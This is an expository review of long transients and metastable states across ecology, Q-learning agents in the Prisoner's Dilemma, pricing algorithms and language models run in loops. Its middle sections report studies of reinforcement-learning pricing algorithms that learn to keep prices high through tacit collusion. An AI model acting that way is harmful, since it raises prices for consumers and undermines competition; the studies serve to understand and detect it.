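A sudden shift can have a cause far in the past. *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems*, by Francis, Abbott and colleagues, discusses a possible example from a grassland experiment at Cedar Creek in Minnesota. Several years of added nitrogen allowed two European species to displace a diverse mix of native grasses. After the nitrogen additions stopped, the European species stayed dominant for decades, even though the soil had returned to its original low nitrogen level.

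Francis and colleagues offer two explanations. Both kinds of vegetation may be stable in poor soil, in which case the native grasses will not come back without help. Or the European-dominated state may be a saddle that the grassland is slowly leaving. In that case the native grasses will eventually return because the nitrogen treatment ended decades earlier. Most years have something unusual in their weather or grazing records, so an ecologist who searched the records for the year the grasses returned would probably find a plausible trigger and could easily mistake it for the cause.

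Even when a shift has a recent trigger, the trigger may look ordinary. In *Mechanisms causing the transition between spatial pattern long transients*, Xu and DeAngelis (2025) simulated two competing water plants and a weevil that eats the stronger one. By about day 4,000 the plants had formed moving stripes, which lasted for more than 9,000 days. The simulation added a few weevils every 300 days. The batch added on day 13,200 set off a chain of local effects that left a small patch of the stronger plant free of weevils. The first visible irregularity appeared around day 13,420, and by day 14,150 expanding rings had replaced the stripes.

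Since the stripes formed, about thirty earlier batches had arrived without breaking them up. A search for an unusual event would therefore have missed the trigger, which was a routine event more than 200 days earlier. Conditions in the simulation were not entirely constant, because Xu and DeAngelis also made the weevils more damaging from day 13,000. They treat this change as independent of the first irregularity, but it later helped to clear away the old stripes.

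An investigator should therefore search back at least to the start of the steady phase. Comparing other runs that received the same suspected trigger also helps. If most of them carried on unchanged, the trigger is at most part of the explanation, and the state of the system when the trigger arrived must matter too.

### What a record can reveal

Abbott and Dakos (2020), in *Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality in a classic model*, note that ecologists may assume a state is a stable equilibrium simply because it is common or lasts a long time. Francis and colleagues show how this assumption can mislead, using simulated data for which the true dynamics are known. In their model, a native species competes with an invader that is rare at first. The state with almost no invaders is a saddle, so the invader eventually takes hold, but the early part of the record looks like a stable equilibrium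 with some noise.

They then fitted the same competition equations to simulated records under two assumptions. When they assumed that the low-invader state was stable, the fitted model implied that every way of managing the invasion would work about equally well, so a manager might choose the cheapest, such as sowing more of the native plant. When they assumed it was a saddle, the model correctly showed that adding natives was the worst option, although it could understate by how much. Standard statistical methods for time series, which don't start from an ecological model, also gave wrong results about the underlying dynamics.

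This test was fairly generous because the fitted equations had the right form in both cases, whereas nobody knows the right form for a real ecosystem. The assumption about stability still determined the advice, so Francis and colleagues recommend working out a plan under each assumption and checking how much the plan changes.

Noise adds to the difficulty because it can either shorten or prolong a transient. Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2021) contrast two simple cases in *Effects of stochasticity on the length and behaviour of ecological transients*. In a salmon population where nearly every fish breeds at age two, large and small year groups can alternate for many years, but random variation in breeding age evens them out sooner. In a predator–prey system whose cycles would otherwise slowly die away, random disturbances can keep them going indefinitely.

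Dungeness crabs on the US west coast seem to resemble the second case. In a model fitted to data from eight ports, the irregular fluctuations in their numbers come from random shocks, each followed by a slow return towards a stable equilibrium. An observer could watch for 45 years and still wrongly conclude that the population is chaotic, because new shocks keep arriving before the effects of the old ones have died away. A longer record alone would not fix this, because the observer also needs some idea of how the population would behave without the shocks.

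Cushing and colleagues likewise recommend studying longer records together with biological models, and note that ecology has very few such pairings. They also call for experiments that measure how much time a population spends near each state. These measurements would help distinguish repeated visits to a saddle from jumps between two stable states, which can look much the same in a single time series.

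### Keeping a good transient going

No single repair will make a desirable transient state last. Francis and colleagues argue that managers have to keep intervening for as long as they want to maintain it. At Lake Christina in Minnesota, removing plankton-eating fish cleared the water for up to ten years at a time, but the lake always became turbid again. Long-term data suggest that turbid water is now its only stable state.

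The choice of intervention matters as much as its frequency. In the invasion model, Francis and colleagues intervened whenever the invader's density rose above 0.02, but at most once a year. Removing some of both species worked best. Adding natives alone required much more frequent intervention and controlled the invader much less well. The time until the next invasion depends mainly on how few invaders are left, and adding natives does little to reduce their number, even though it makes the ecosystem look healthier.

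Francis and colleagues describe a simulated food chain in which a top predator fluctuates irregularly for a long time and then dies out. Small, rare adjustments can prevent the extinction, but they must continue indefinitely. Cushing and colleagues proposed a similar scheme for flour beetles, in which researchers forecast the next count and adjust the number of insects whenever the population is about to move away from the saddle. The scheme requires a model that can forecast this move.

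Managers can wait out an undesirable transient, but it can also make a successful repair look like a failure. After managers cut the inflow of phosphorus to eight European and American lakes, water quality improved in all eight, but only after 5 to 30 years, so a reviewer in the fourth year would have concluded that every repair had failed.

### From ecosystems to agents

The reasoning about observation time does not depend on biology, so it also applies to AI agents, as does the problem of choosing a unit of time. A record that is long in years may be short for the system. On the Scotian Shelf, 20 years is only five to eight generations of fish, while plankton go through 40 to 100 generations in three to eight weeks. Ecologists can measure time in generations because that is the pace at which populations renew themselves, but agents have no agreed equivalent.

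The argument about upkeep probably applies to agents too. If an agent behaves well only for a while after a fresh start, regular restarts could preserve the good behaviour, provided each one comes before the behaviour changes. As with the native plants, though, a restart could reset the wrong thing, for example by clearing the conversation when the cause is in the notes file.

Neither the beetle equations nor the durations apply to AI agents. For example, sixty generations of voles can't be used to estimate how many tool calls an agent can make before its behaviour changes.

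Agents have one large advantage as objects of study, because a developer can run many copies of an agent from the same saved state. There is only one Scotian Shelf, and its climate keeps changing. Testing agents is therefore much closer to Jillson's incubator experiment than to studying a fishery, and a developer can run far more copies than Jillson's four bottles.

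## Learning agents simple enough to analyse exactly

For a few very simple agents, researchers can write down the complete rule for how the agent changes, read every number in its state and work out where it must end up, rather than only run many copies. The two learners that cooperated for two million steps in the Prisoner's Dilemma are the clearest case. Goll and colleagues derived equations that explain both the long cooperation and its collapse.

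### How the two agents learn

If both agents cooperate, each scores 3, and if both defect, each scores 1. If only one defects, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. An agent therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, and mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing alone. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds, so neither can punish the other for defecting.

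Each agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate, or Q-value, of what each action is worth in the long term. After every step, the agent revises the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q − old Q)

Here best Q is the higher of the agent's two current estimates, and the target is reward + γ × best Q. The learning rate α is 0.01, so each update moves the estimate one per cent of the way to its target. The discount factor γ, which sets how much the future counts, is 0.8. The estimate for the action not taken does not change.

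The agents mostly take the action with the higher estimate but sometimes try the other one. They follow the Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of cooperating is

1 / (1 + e^((Q_D − Q_C)/T))

where Q_D and Q_C are the estimates for defecting and cooperating. The temperature T sets how much the agents experiment, and here it is always 1. If an agent's two estimates differ by 5, it takes the lower-valued action about once in 150 steps. If they differ by 10, it does so about once in 22,000.

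### The estimate that lags behind

Goll and colleagues started one run with the agents cooperating 50 and 48 per cent of the time. Within a few hundred steps, the second agent almost always defected, while the first still cooperated about a quarter of the time. This uneven phase lasted about 70,000 steps, and then the agents began to oscillate permanently. In the two-million-step run, the agents started by cooperating 90 and 70 per cent of the time. When their cooperation broke down, they went through the same uneven phase before oscillating.

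In the uneven phase, the first agent scores 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting against an opponent that always defects. Adding the discounted value of future rounds gives targets of 4 and 5. The first agent takes both actions often, so both its estimates soon reach their targets, and the difference of 1 makes it cooperate 27 per cent of the time. Against an opponent that cooperates that often, the second agent's targets are about 9.1 for cooperating and 10.4 for defecting. If its estimates matched these targets, it would cooperate about 22 per cent of the time.

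They don't match, because the second agent's estimate for cooperating began near zero and changes only when that agent cooperates. Because the estimate is low, the agent rarely cooperates, so the estimate rises slowly. Even as it rises, the agent's behaviour hardly changes, since the probability of cooperating is below 0.2 per cent whether the estimate is 1 or 4.

Once the estimate has nearly caught up, the second agent cooperates more and the first agent's rewards rise. The first agent mostly defects, so its estimate for defecting rises much faster than its estimate for cooperating, and it almost stops cooperating. This lowers the second agent's rewards, so its estimate for defecting falls towards its estimate for cooperating, and it cooperates even more. The agents have now swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

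The same lag explains the two million steps of cooperation. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 to each agent, while defecting once against a cooperator and then returning to cooperation is worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. An agent with accurate estimates would mostly defect. But if its estimate for defecting gets stuck early on at 2.5, which is 12.5 below its estimate for cooperating, it defects only about once in 270,000 steps. Each defection raises the low estimate by about 0.145, which shortens the wait for the next one by about 13 per cent. The waits add up to roughly two million steps, and the first five account for half of that. The later defections come in quick succession, so the cooperation seems to end abruptly.

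More generally, if the gap between the two estimates is g, cooperation lasts for about

e^g / (0.01 × (g + 2)) steps

Near g = 12.5, one extra point in the gap multiplies the lifetime of cooperation by about 2.5. For a given gap, lifetimes vary by only about a quarter around their average, far less than if a single random event ended cooperation. The first few hundred steps, when the estimate for defecting gets stuck at a level set by chance, therefore largely determine when cooperation will end.

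The formula also helps resolve a discrepancy in the paper. To analyse the agents, Goll and colleagues built a model without randomness, in which each action's estimate moves at every step by an amount scaled to the probability of taking that action. When both agents start at 90 per cent cooperation, the model eventually reaches its equilibrium. The text of the January 2025 preprint gives the time this takes as four billion steps, but a figure caption gives 4 × 10⁷, or 40 million. From that start, the estimate for defecting begins at −1.1 and can only rise while the agents cooperate, and the estimate for cooperating can't exceed 15. The gap between them is therefore at most 16.1, which limits the cooperative phase to about 60 million steps, so the caption's figure is almost certainly right.

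### Why earlier models predicted quick convergence

Researchers had modelled Q-learning with equations since 2003, and their models predicted that these agents would converge within a few hundred steps. The models assumed that the agent updates both estimates at every step, so neither can lag. The term γ × best Q is then the same in both updates and cancels out of the difference between the estimates, so the discount factor has no effect on behaviour. That difference moves one per cent of the remaining distance to its target at every step, so after 500 steps less than one per cent of the initial error remains.

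Some of these researchers noticed in 2010 that the model did not match the algorithm. They changed the algorithm so that an agent learns more from actions it rarely takes, and argued that the new version was better behaved. A 2019 model, from a group that included Barfuss, who also co-wrote the new analysis, fits agents that collect a large batch of experience before each update. It agrees well with simulations for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 steps. So the earlier equations describe real algorithms, though not the standard one, and the seemingly minor choice of when to update determines whether the long steady phase exists.

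Results for another type of learner support the view that the delay comes from the stored estimates and not from the game. In logit dynamics, one player at a time picks a new action, favouring those with higher payoffs given what the others are doing. Because players respond to true payoffs, they have no out-of-date estimates to correct. *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2012) proves that in games where every player has a dominant strategy, as defecting is here, the time to reach long-run behaviour stays bounded as the noise falls.

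The long steady phases also depend on the starting values. They did not occur when Goll and colleagues started all estimates around 25, the highest value any action could have. This is probably because every action at first returns less than estimated, so its estimate falls and the agent tries the other one. With a discount factor of 0.97, by contrast, cooperating forever is worth 100, which allows a much wider gap. From one set of starting values, cooperation then lasted for more steps than a computer could feasibly simulate, although the equations show that it is not an equilibrium.

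### A slow hidden variable, not a ghost

The model has a single equilibrium, at which each agent cooperates 22.7 per cent of the time. The discount factor affects the stability of this equilibrium but not its position. When the discount factor is below about 0.75, the agents spiral in towards the equilibrium. At about 0.75, a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation makes the equilibrium unstable and creates a stable cycle around it. At 0.8, any difference between the agents, however small, leads to that cycle. Above about 0.95, the equilibrium becomes a saddle.

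This bifurcation explains the oscillations at the end of the run, but not the long cooperation before them. The cooperation lasts because the estimate for the rarely chosen action acts as a slow hidden variable, as in a slow-fast system. This estimate rises faster the higher it gets, unlike a variable that drifts at a fixed small rate. The long cooperation isn't a saddle-node ghost, because the system's only equilibrium has no other to merge with.

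The cooperative phase probably also meets the strict condition that changing some parameter, here the temperature, can make its lifetime as long as one likes. With the gap at 12.5, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would reduce defections from one in 270,000 steps to one in 72 billion, and lowering it further would make them arbitrarily rare.

### How pricing studies decide that learning is over

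Research on pricing algorithms faces the same problem with more at stake. If algorithms learn by themselves to keep prices high, competition authorities need to know whether the high prices would last. The usual convergence test comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). It requires 100,000 periods without a change in any preferred price, and nearly all the sessions in that paper passed it.

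Their two algorithms chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period. Each algorithm therefore faced 225 possible situations and kept 3,375 estimates, one for each price in each situation. The probability of trying a random price fell over time as e^(−βt). With β = 0.00001, in the middle of the range they studied, sessions took 850,000 periods on average to pass the convergence test. By then, each algorithm was trying a random price about once in 5,000 periods. It made about 35 random choices in the final 100,000 periods, and would have made about 20 more if the session had continued for ever.

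So the algorithms pass the test when hardly anything is left that could change their preferences. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that convergence comes only when experimentation has nearly ended. Most of the 225 situations probably don't arise even once during the window, so the algorithm doesn't revise its estimates for them and its preferences there can't change. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, Frick notes, researchers usually declare convergence when the reward stays above a set threshold for some time, often one based on human performance. That rule measures performance, so an agent could pass it while its strategy was still changing.

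Calvano and colleagues supplemented the convergence test with other checks. In 1,000 sessions at one setting, profits ended on average 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In about half the sessions, each algorithm's strategy was an exact best response to the other's, and on average the algorithms gave up only 0.2 per cent of their possible payoff. The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period. The rival responded by cutting its price, and in most cases both returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time.

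This is good evidence that the final strategies support each other. Algorithms without memory, which can't punish, made only modest extra profits in the same experiment. But a strategy that is a best response to a rival's frozen strategy may not last if both algorithms keep experimenting.

The high prices also depended on which algorithms were paired. When Calvano and colleagues matched algorithms from different sessions and switched off experimentation, the profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. Each algorithm had passed the convergence test, yet it changed its strategy when paired with a new partner.

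### Whether collusion lasts without memory

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) summarises the dispute that followed. On one view, collusion is genuine if the threat of punishment sustains the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms merely fail to discover that undercutting would be more profitable. The economists Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive results to imperfect exploration. If they are right, the high prices result from when the algorithms stopped experimenting.

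Algorithms without memory can't sustain collusion through punishment, so the open question is how long it lasts. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, traced it to the same kind of out-of-date estimate that Goll and colleagues described. While two learners cooperate, occasional experiments make defection look attractive. One switches to defection and the other soon follows. Joint defection yields low rewards, so both lower their estimate of its value. While they defect, neither revises its estimate for cooperation, which still reflects the period when both cooperated, so they return to cooperating.

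The result is a cycle in which the agents cooperate most of the time. If the cycle is an attractor, each spell of cooperation ends, but cooperation keeps returning for as long as the agents run. Banchio and Mantegazza also show that the cycle disappears when the algorithm updates all actions at the same speed.

Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such cycles eventually end too. They study games in which the lowest price wins the market and the only strict Nash equilibrium is for both sellers to charge the lowest price available. Without experiments, two learners charging the same price can stay there for ever, as long as each has a lower estimate for every other price. Xu and Zhao use stochastic stability to find out which of these states would survive occasional experiments. If each agent experiments with a small constant probability ε, a state is stochastically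 stable when the share of time the system spends in it over an unlimited run does not shrink to zero as ε does.

Xu and Zhao prove that only the competitive state passes. A single experiment can move the system out of any collusive state, and a series of single experiments leads to the competitive state. Leaving the competitive state takes at least two simultaneous experiments. If ε is 0.00001, single experiments occur about every 100,000 periods and simultaneous ones about every ten billion, so the system enters the competitive state far more easily than it leaves.

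Prices don't fall steadily on the way to the competitive state, which complicated the proof. The agents undercut each other, jump back to high prices and start again, so the price record looks like an endless cycle. But each cycle lowers some estimate that was too high. A monitoring test that compared behaviour in one cycle with behaviour in the next would miss this hidden change.

Experiments can also undo that progress. When an agent tries an unprofitable low price, the update still adds the discounted value of its best price, so the agent comes to overvalue the low price. Xu and Zhao therefore model the process as a random walk that starts L steps from the competitive state, with probability p of moving closer and q of moving away. The expected time to reach the competitive state grows roughly in proportion to L if p is larger than q, but exponentially if q is larger. By their formula,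 covering 50 steps with p = 0.3 and q = 0.2 takes about 480 moves on average. Swapping the two probabilities raises that to about 19 billion.

In simulations, a higher discount factor makes the walk longer and shifts it away from the competitive state, which explains why earlier studies seldom saw collusion end. If at least one agent avoids trying unprofitable prices, collusion ends within a manageable time. If the agents update every action at every step, only the competitive state can last, even if they never experiment.

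Xu and Zhao also tested Banchio and Mantegazza's cycles in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The earlier theory assumes an extremely small learning rate and predicts that less experimentation produces more cooperation. At moderate payoffs, however, cutting the experimentation rate from 0.1 to 0.00001 reduced cooperation. With a low learning rate, the agents ended in mutual defection even when defecting against a cooperator yielded only 7 per cent more than cooperating. Xu and Zhao's explanation is that the two agents can stay nearly symmetrical for a long time, but once small differences build up, they fall into defection and rarely get out, so the cycle in these settings is a long transient.

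Their theorem doesn't cover the Boltzmann rule, under which an agent rarely tries an action with a very low estimate. Xu and Zhao cite a proof by Dolgopolov that, with this rule, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be stochastically stable under some conditions. Stochastic stability describes what happens as experimentation vanishes, and an agent that experiments at a fixed rate may behave quite differently. The proof therefore doesn't contradict Goll and colleagues, who kept the temperature at 1.

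Stochastic stability also does not indicate how long a system takes to reach its final state. In *Path to Stochastic Stability*, Jaleel and Shamma (2018) compare two learning rules with the same stochastically stable states. Under both, the time to leave a group of states is of the order of e^(H/T), where T is the noise level and H is the height of the barrier around the group. For any group that traps both rules, the barrier is lower under the rule that needs less information. The two rules therefore behave the same in the long run but can differ greatly in the short and medium term. Jaleel and Shamma consider short- and medium-term behaviour as important as long-run behaviour for engineered systems with a limited life.

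*Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (2011) defines metastability for the transient phase, before a system reaches its long-run distribution. A system is metastable if its pattern of behaviour stays close to one probability distribution over periods shorter than the time it needs to reach its long-run distribution, but jumps from one distribution to another over some multiple of that time. In coordination games, the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of players, and the long-run distribution then becomes much less useful as a prediction.

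### Whether collusion lasts with memory

Xu and Zhao's result doesn't settle the argument about Calvano and colleagues' colluding algorithms, which remember the previous period and can punish. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, study agents with that kind of memory in the Prisoner's Dilemma and keep the experimentation and learning rates constant. Each agent has 16 possible strategies, so there are 256 strategy pairs. The agents never settle permanently on one pair, which makes a convergence test pointless, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time the agents spend in each pair.

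Two of the pairs matter most. In one, both agents always defect. In the other, both play "win-stay, lose-shift": they cooperate if they both made the same choice in the previous round and defect otherwise. After a lone defection, both defect once and then cooperate again. Each of these pairs can be a Nash equilibrium. An agent leaves one when experiments reverse the order of two estimates, which happens more easily the closer the estimates are. Meylahn and Schäfer compare the gaps between the estimates at the two equilibria and predict that the agents will spend more time at the one with the larger gap. In simulations, the prediction scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on a standard measure of classification accuracy, where 1 is perfect. For some payoffs and settings, cooperation dominated even though the agents never stopped experimenting.

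This result counters the claim that cooperation among such learners always depends on fading experimentation, but it has limits. Meylahn and Schäfer conjecture, but don't prove, that the shares of time settle to fixed values. They also apply their theory only to settings where the shares settled within a fixed simulation time, so it may not cover the settings with the most persistent states. The game also has only two actions, while the pricing algorithms have 15.

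*Learning to Charge More* describes another theoretical result suggesting that collusion can last. In a 2023 paper, Possnig analysed a different family of learning algorithms in a market where firms choose quantities, and found that these algorithms have a positive probability of converging to a collusive equilibrium when they use richer information than the previous period's price.

Collusion between agents without memory is therefore temporary if they experiment rarely and without favouring any price, though it may last longer than any business. But in some settings, agents with memory can reach collusion that lasts. The standard convergence test doesn't distinguish temporary from lasting collusion, because both pass it once experimentation has faded.

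### From two actions to larger agents

In the two-action games, the agent learns about an option only by choosing it, which may be common in larger agents too. Such an agent can hold a wrong estimate of one option for a very long time, because while it keeps choosing the other, it gets no data that would correct the error.

A language-model agent with a notes file could get into a similar position. Suppose a search tool fails twice by chance early in a run, and the agent writes down that the tool is unreliable. It then avoids the tool, so nothing corrects the note. After many tasks, a few rare successes with the tool might lead the agent to rewrite the note and change how it works. Experiments would have to show whether this happens in practice. A language model can also reconsider a note without any new experience, or lose it when the system shortens its history, so we have no reason to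 expect the lifetime formula for Q-learners to hold.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends treating the strategies of adaptive agents as the variables of a dynamical system, and warns that feedback loops, chaos and sudden transitions have more opportunity to arise when several agents adapt at once. *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023) proves that agents in a network converge to a single equilibrium if they experiment enough. How much they need to experiment depends on the payoffs and on the largest number of neighbours any agent has. In a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, the required amount doesn't rise as the ring grows. But the proof uses simplified equations in which every estimate changes at every step, and these fail to describe standard Q-learning even with two agents.

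For language models, researchers have so far had to run experiments for longer to see whether behaviour changes. The consultancy Keystone repeated the 300-period pricing experiment of Fish and colleagues for 3,000 periods with newer models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. Each agent sees only the last 100 periods, so the longer run replaces that history about 30 times instead of three. It can reveal changes that take a few thousand periods, but there is no calculation like the one for Q-learners to show whether 3,000 is enough. An investigator can work out what each of a Q-learner's estimates should be and compare it with the stored value, even while the agent's behaviour is perfectly steady, but a language model's notes have no such target.

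## Language models run in loops

With language models, researchers have to look for attractors by experiment. They repeatedly feed a model its own output, or another model's, and record where the text ends up. The main experiments run for only 15 to 200 rounds, mostly without tools, compared with millions of steps for the Q-learners. They are still the most direct evidence on whether language models have attractors or metastable states.

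### What carries over to the next step

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so whatever persists is in the text and files around it. *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's state as all the information it retains from one step to the next, including files and the results of tool calls. Even a list of registered tools can carry state from one session into the next, as Wang (2026) points out in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*.

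The state also depends on the update rule, which is what the surrounding software does with each output. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, separates this rule from the model. The software might replace the old text with the new output, or append the output to a transcript.

In a loop where each passage replaces the last, the rules are fixed because the next passage depends only on the current one and chance. In a loop that adds each message to a growing transcript, whether the rules are fixed depends on what counts as the state. If the state is just the latest message, the rules change at every step, because the model reads each message after a longer history. If the state is the whole transcript, the rules stay fixed, but no state can recur because each is longer than the last, so the loop strictly has no equilibrium or cycle. A steady phase could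 still end simply because the transcript has become long enough, much as a slowly changing hidden variable can end one.

The text stops growing when it fills the context window. The probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) depend only on the tokens inside the window (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026, *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*). Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, therefore treat a model as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. With T possible tokens and a window of K tokens, the chain has on the order of T^K states. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) states a theorem for simpler models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. If every context can eventually lead to every other, and the chain has no fixed period, the share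 of time spent in each context converges to a single long-run distribution.

Plain sampling gives every token some probability, so a full window of K tokens can turn into any other within K steps. The model will therefore eventually leave any pattern of text, even one that looks like an attractor. But with 100,000 possible tokens and a window of a million, the number of contexts has about five million digits, so no run will last long enough for the long-run distribution to describe its behaviour. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which can make some patterns impossible to leave. In practice, then, it is more useful to ask how long a pattern lasts.

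### Paraphrases that alternate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The texts were 1,000 English sentences, 300 English paragraphs and 400 Chinese sentences. Each version resembled the one from two rounds before, even though there are many ways to word a sentence. In one example, the Senate filibuster was called a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

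The score for this alternation is one minus the average edit distance between each version and the version two rounds earlier, so exact repetition scores 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60. A single paraphrase typically has an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, which would give a score of 0.32.

Wang and colleagues say the cycle arises because paraphrasing is reversible, in that the original is always a good paraphrase of its own paraphrase. As the rounds went on, the models became more confident about the next version, and each version became easier to predict from the one that followed. Polishing a text or translating it back and forth produced the same two-step pattern.

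The cycle also persisted when the researchers switched randomly among four prompts or alternated among four models, and raising the temperature didn't break it before the text turned to nonsense. Altering 5 per cent of the text after every round by replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words lowered it to 0.62. This resistance to disturbance is better evidence for an attractor than the repetition alone.

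The experiment may overstate how stable the cycle is. At each round the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable one, which removes much of the noise that could move a text out of the cycle. Choosing a candidate at random instead weakened the alternation. The experiment also ran for only 15 rounds, and seven repetitions of a two-step cycle are too few to show that it never ends.

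The state carried from one step to the next mattered more than the choice of model. When the model was also given the previous version and its output had to differ from that too, the cycle lengthened from two steps to three.

### Rewriting and negating

In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, Tacheny (2025) compared two prompts, each run in a loop on the same model with eight billion parameters. Both loops started from the same sentence about music and ran for 50 steps. Tacheny tracked them with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together.

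In the first loop, the prompt was to make the text slightly more natural while keeping its meaning. Similarity between successive sentences stayed between 0.82 and 0.95, where 1 means identical, and similarity to the starting sentence levelled off at about 0.75. In the second loop, the prompt was to summarise the text and then negate its main idea. Similarity between successive sentences mostly fluctuated between 0.2 and 0.6, and no stable group of sentences formed. Tacheny calls the first loop contractive and the second exploratory, and concludes that the prompt determines which behaviour appears.

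A clustering algorithm found two steady phases in the contractive loop, one from step 0 to step 18 and another from step 21 to step 50. An evaluator who stopped at step 15 would have reported the first phase as final. Tacheny treats the first phase as a transient and the second as convergence. That may be correct, but the second phase had lasted only 30 steps when the record ended.

This looks like a small metastable state, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single run and the number of phases depends on the clustering threshold. A stricter threshold gave five phases and a looser one gave only one. Tacheny also uses "attractor" for the centre of any cluster, including the first, even though the loop left that cluster without being disturbed.

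Tacheny saw no oscillation, whereas Wang and colleagues found it everywhere. Part of the difference may come from how they measured it. Replacing "safeguard" with "protection" changes many letters but little meaning, so a loop can alternate between wordings while its embedding barely changes.

### Chance and memory

Two identical loops can end up in different places even if nothing disturbs them. Kaplanski ran 30-step loops, mainly on GPT-4o mini, and sorted the final texts into clusters. In the main setting, where each output is added to a growing transcript, pairs of undisturbed runs from the same prompt ended in different clusters about 35 per cent of the time. A change of cluster is therefore weak evidence that something disturbed the loop.

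Kaplanski then inserted text partway through the runs. About 40 well-matched tokens, or roughly 30 words, were enough to make half the runs finish in a different cluster from their undisturbed counterparts. But 35 per cent would have differed by chance, and the largest increase above that level was only 32 percentage points.

With the same model, whether the push lasted depended on how much text the loop kept in memory. When the loop kept only its latest 12,000 characters, about 16 per cent of runs moved to a new cluster and were still there at the end, even with 400 inserted tokens. The inserted text usually dropped out of memory within 10 to 15 steps. When the loop kept its full history, about half the runs finished outside their original cluster at 400 tokens, and 75 to 80 per cent at 1,500.

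A dip in one set of results mostly disappeared when the runs were longer. After 30 steps, 51 per cent of full-history runs with 1,500 inserted tokens were still in the cluster they had been pushed into, compared with 32 per cent for 2,000 tokens and 41 per cent for 3,000. After another 50 steps, the shares were 53, 46 and 46 per cent. The dip had suggested some special structure at high doses, but Kaplanski attributes it to the short run and to how the study defined the endpoint.

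### A landscape of states

Song and colleagues measured the chances of moving between states directly. They asked whether those chances satisfy detailed balance, which means that in the long run a system moves from state f to state g exactly as often as it moves back:

π(f) P(g|f) = π(g) P(f|g)

Here π is the share of time spent in a state and P is the chance of each move. If detailed balance holds, every state has a height on a single landscape, and the system tends to move downhill. It can stay in a well until random moves take it out, but it can't keep circulating in one direction. Detailed balance would therefore rule out ghost cycles and heteroclinic cycles, but would still allow a single ghost.

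In one task, a model received a word whose letters add up to 100 (with A = 1 and Z = 26) and had to produce another such word. Each of three models made 20,000 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced five different valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13, and GPT-5 nano produced 645. Of GPT-5 nano's words, 630 could reach one another through some chain of moves from word to word, so the model could not get permanently stuck in any smaller group of them.

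The published counts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 also give a dwell time, the average length of a stay in one state. Starting from "ATTITUDE", the model moved to a different valid word in only 62 of 3,542 attempts. The others failed because the model repeated the word or broke the rule. If a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was, a stay at "ATTITUDE" lasts about 57 attempts on average. Every attempt from "PERSONAL" or "PROBLEM" led back to "ATTITUDE", so a stay at either word lasts one attempt.

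To test detailed balance, Song and colleagues fitted a landscape and compared its height differences with the measured chances of moving each way. The correlation was 0.77 for GPT-5 nano's words and 0.92 for a more elaborate agent that searches for formulas to fit data, based on 50,228 recorded moves. Two control agents whose states were random strings of digits had correlations of 0.37 and 0.43. Fitting the landscape produces some correlation by itself, but with shuffled data the correlation was only 0.15 for the words and about zero for the formulas.

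So these agents come close to detailed balance, at least in tasks where the states are meaningful to the model. But the experiments showed the model one state at a time, which assumes that earlier history doesn't matter. Song and colleagues argue that long-running agents have to condense their history anyway, but accept that this description may fail when an agent relies heavily on tools and its environment. The three-step paraphrase cycle is another likely exception, because it runs in one direction and so violates detailed balance. A two-step cycle doesn't, because each move is the reverse of the other.

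### Models in conversation

Two models talking to each other form a loop with a growing transcript. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics with seven models. When both debaters were copies of one model, conversations from different models started in the same region of the embedding space and then separated by model. The pattern remained when neither copy had a side to defend, and selected debates ended in similar regions when repeated with three random seeds.

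Ko and Geiping also report a separation score, which divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points. They treat values above 1 as a sign of separate regions, and all their models scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But this score exceeds 1 for any data, because the distance between two groups includes the spread of both. Two models with identical sets of end points would score 2. The repeated runs and the differences in style are therefore better evidence of separate regions. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models.

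In debates between different models, the end points were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku moved about 27 per cent of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while GPT-4.1 nano moved about 67 per cent.

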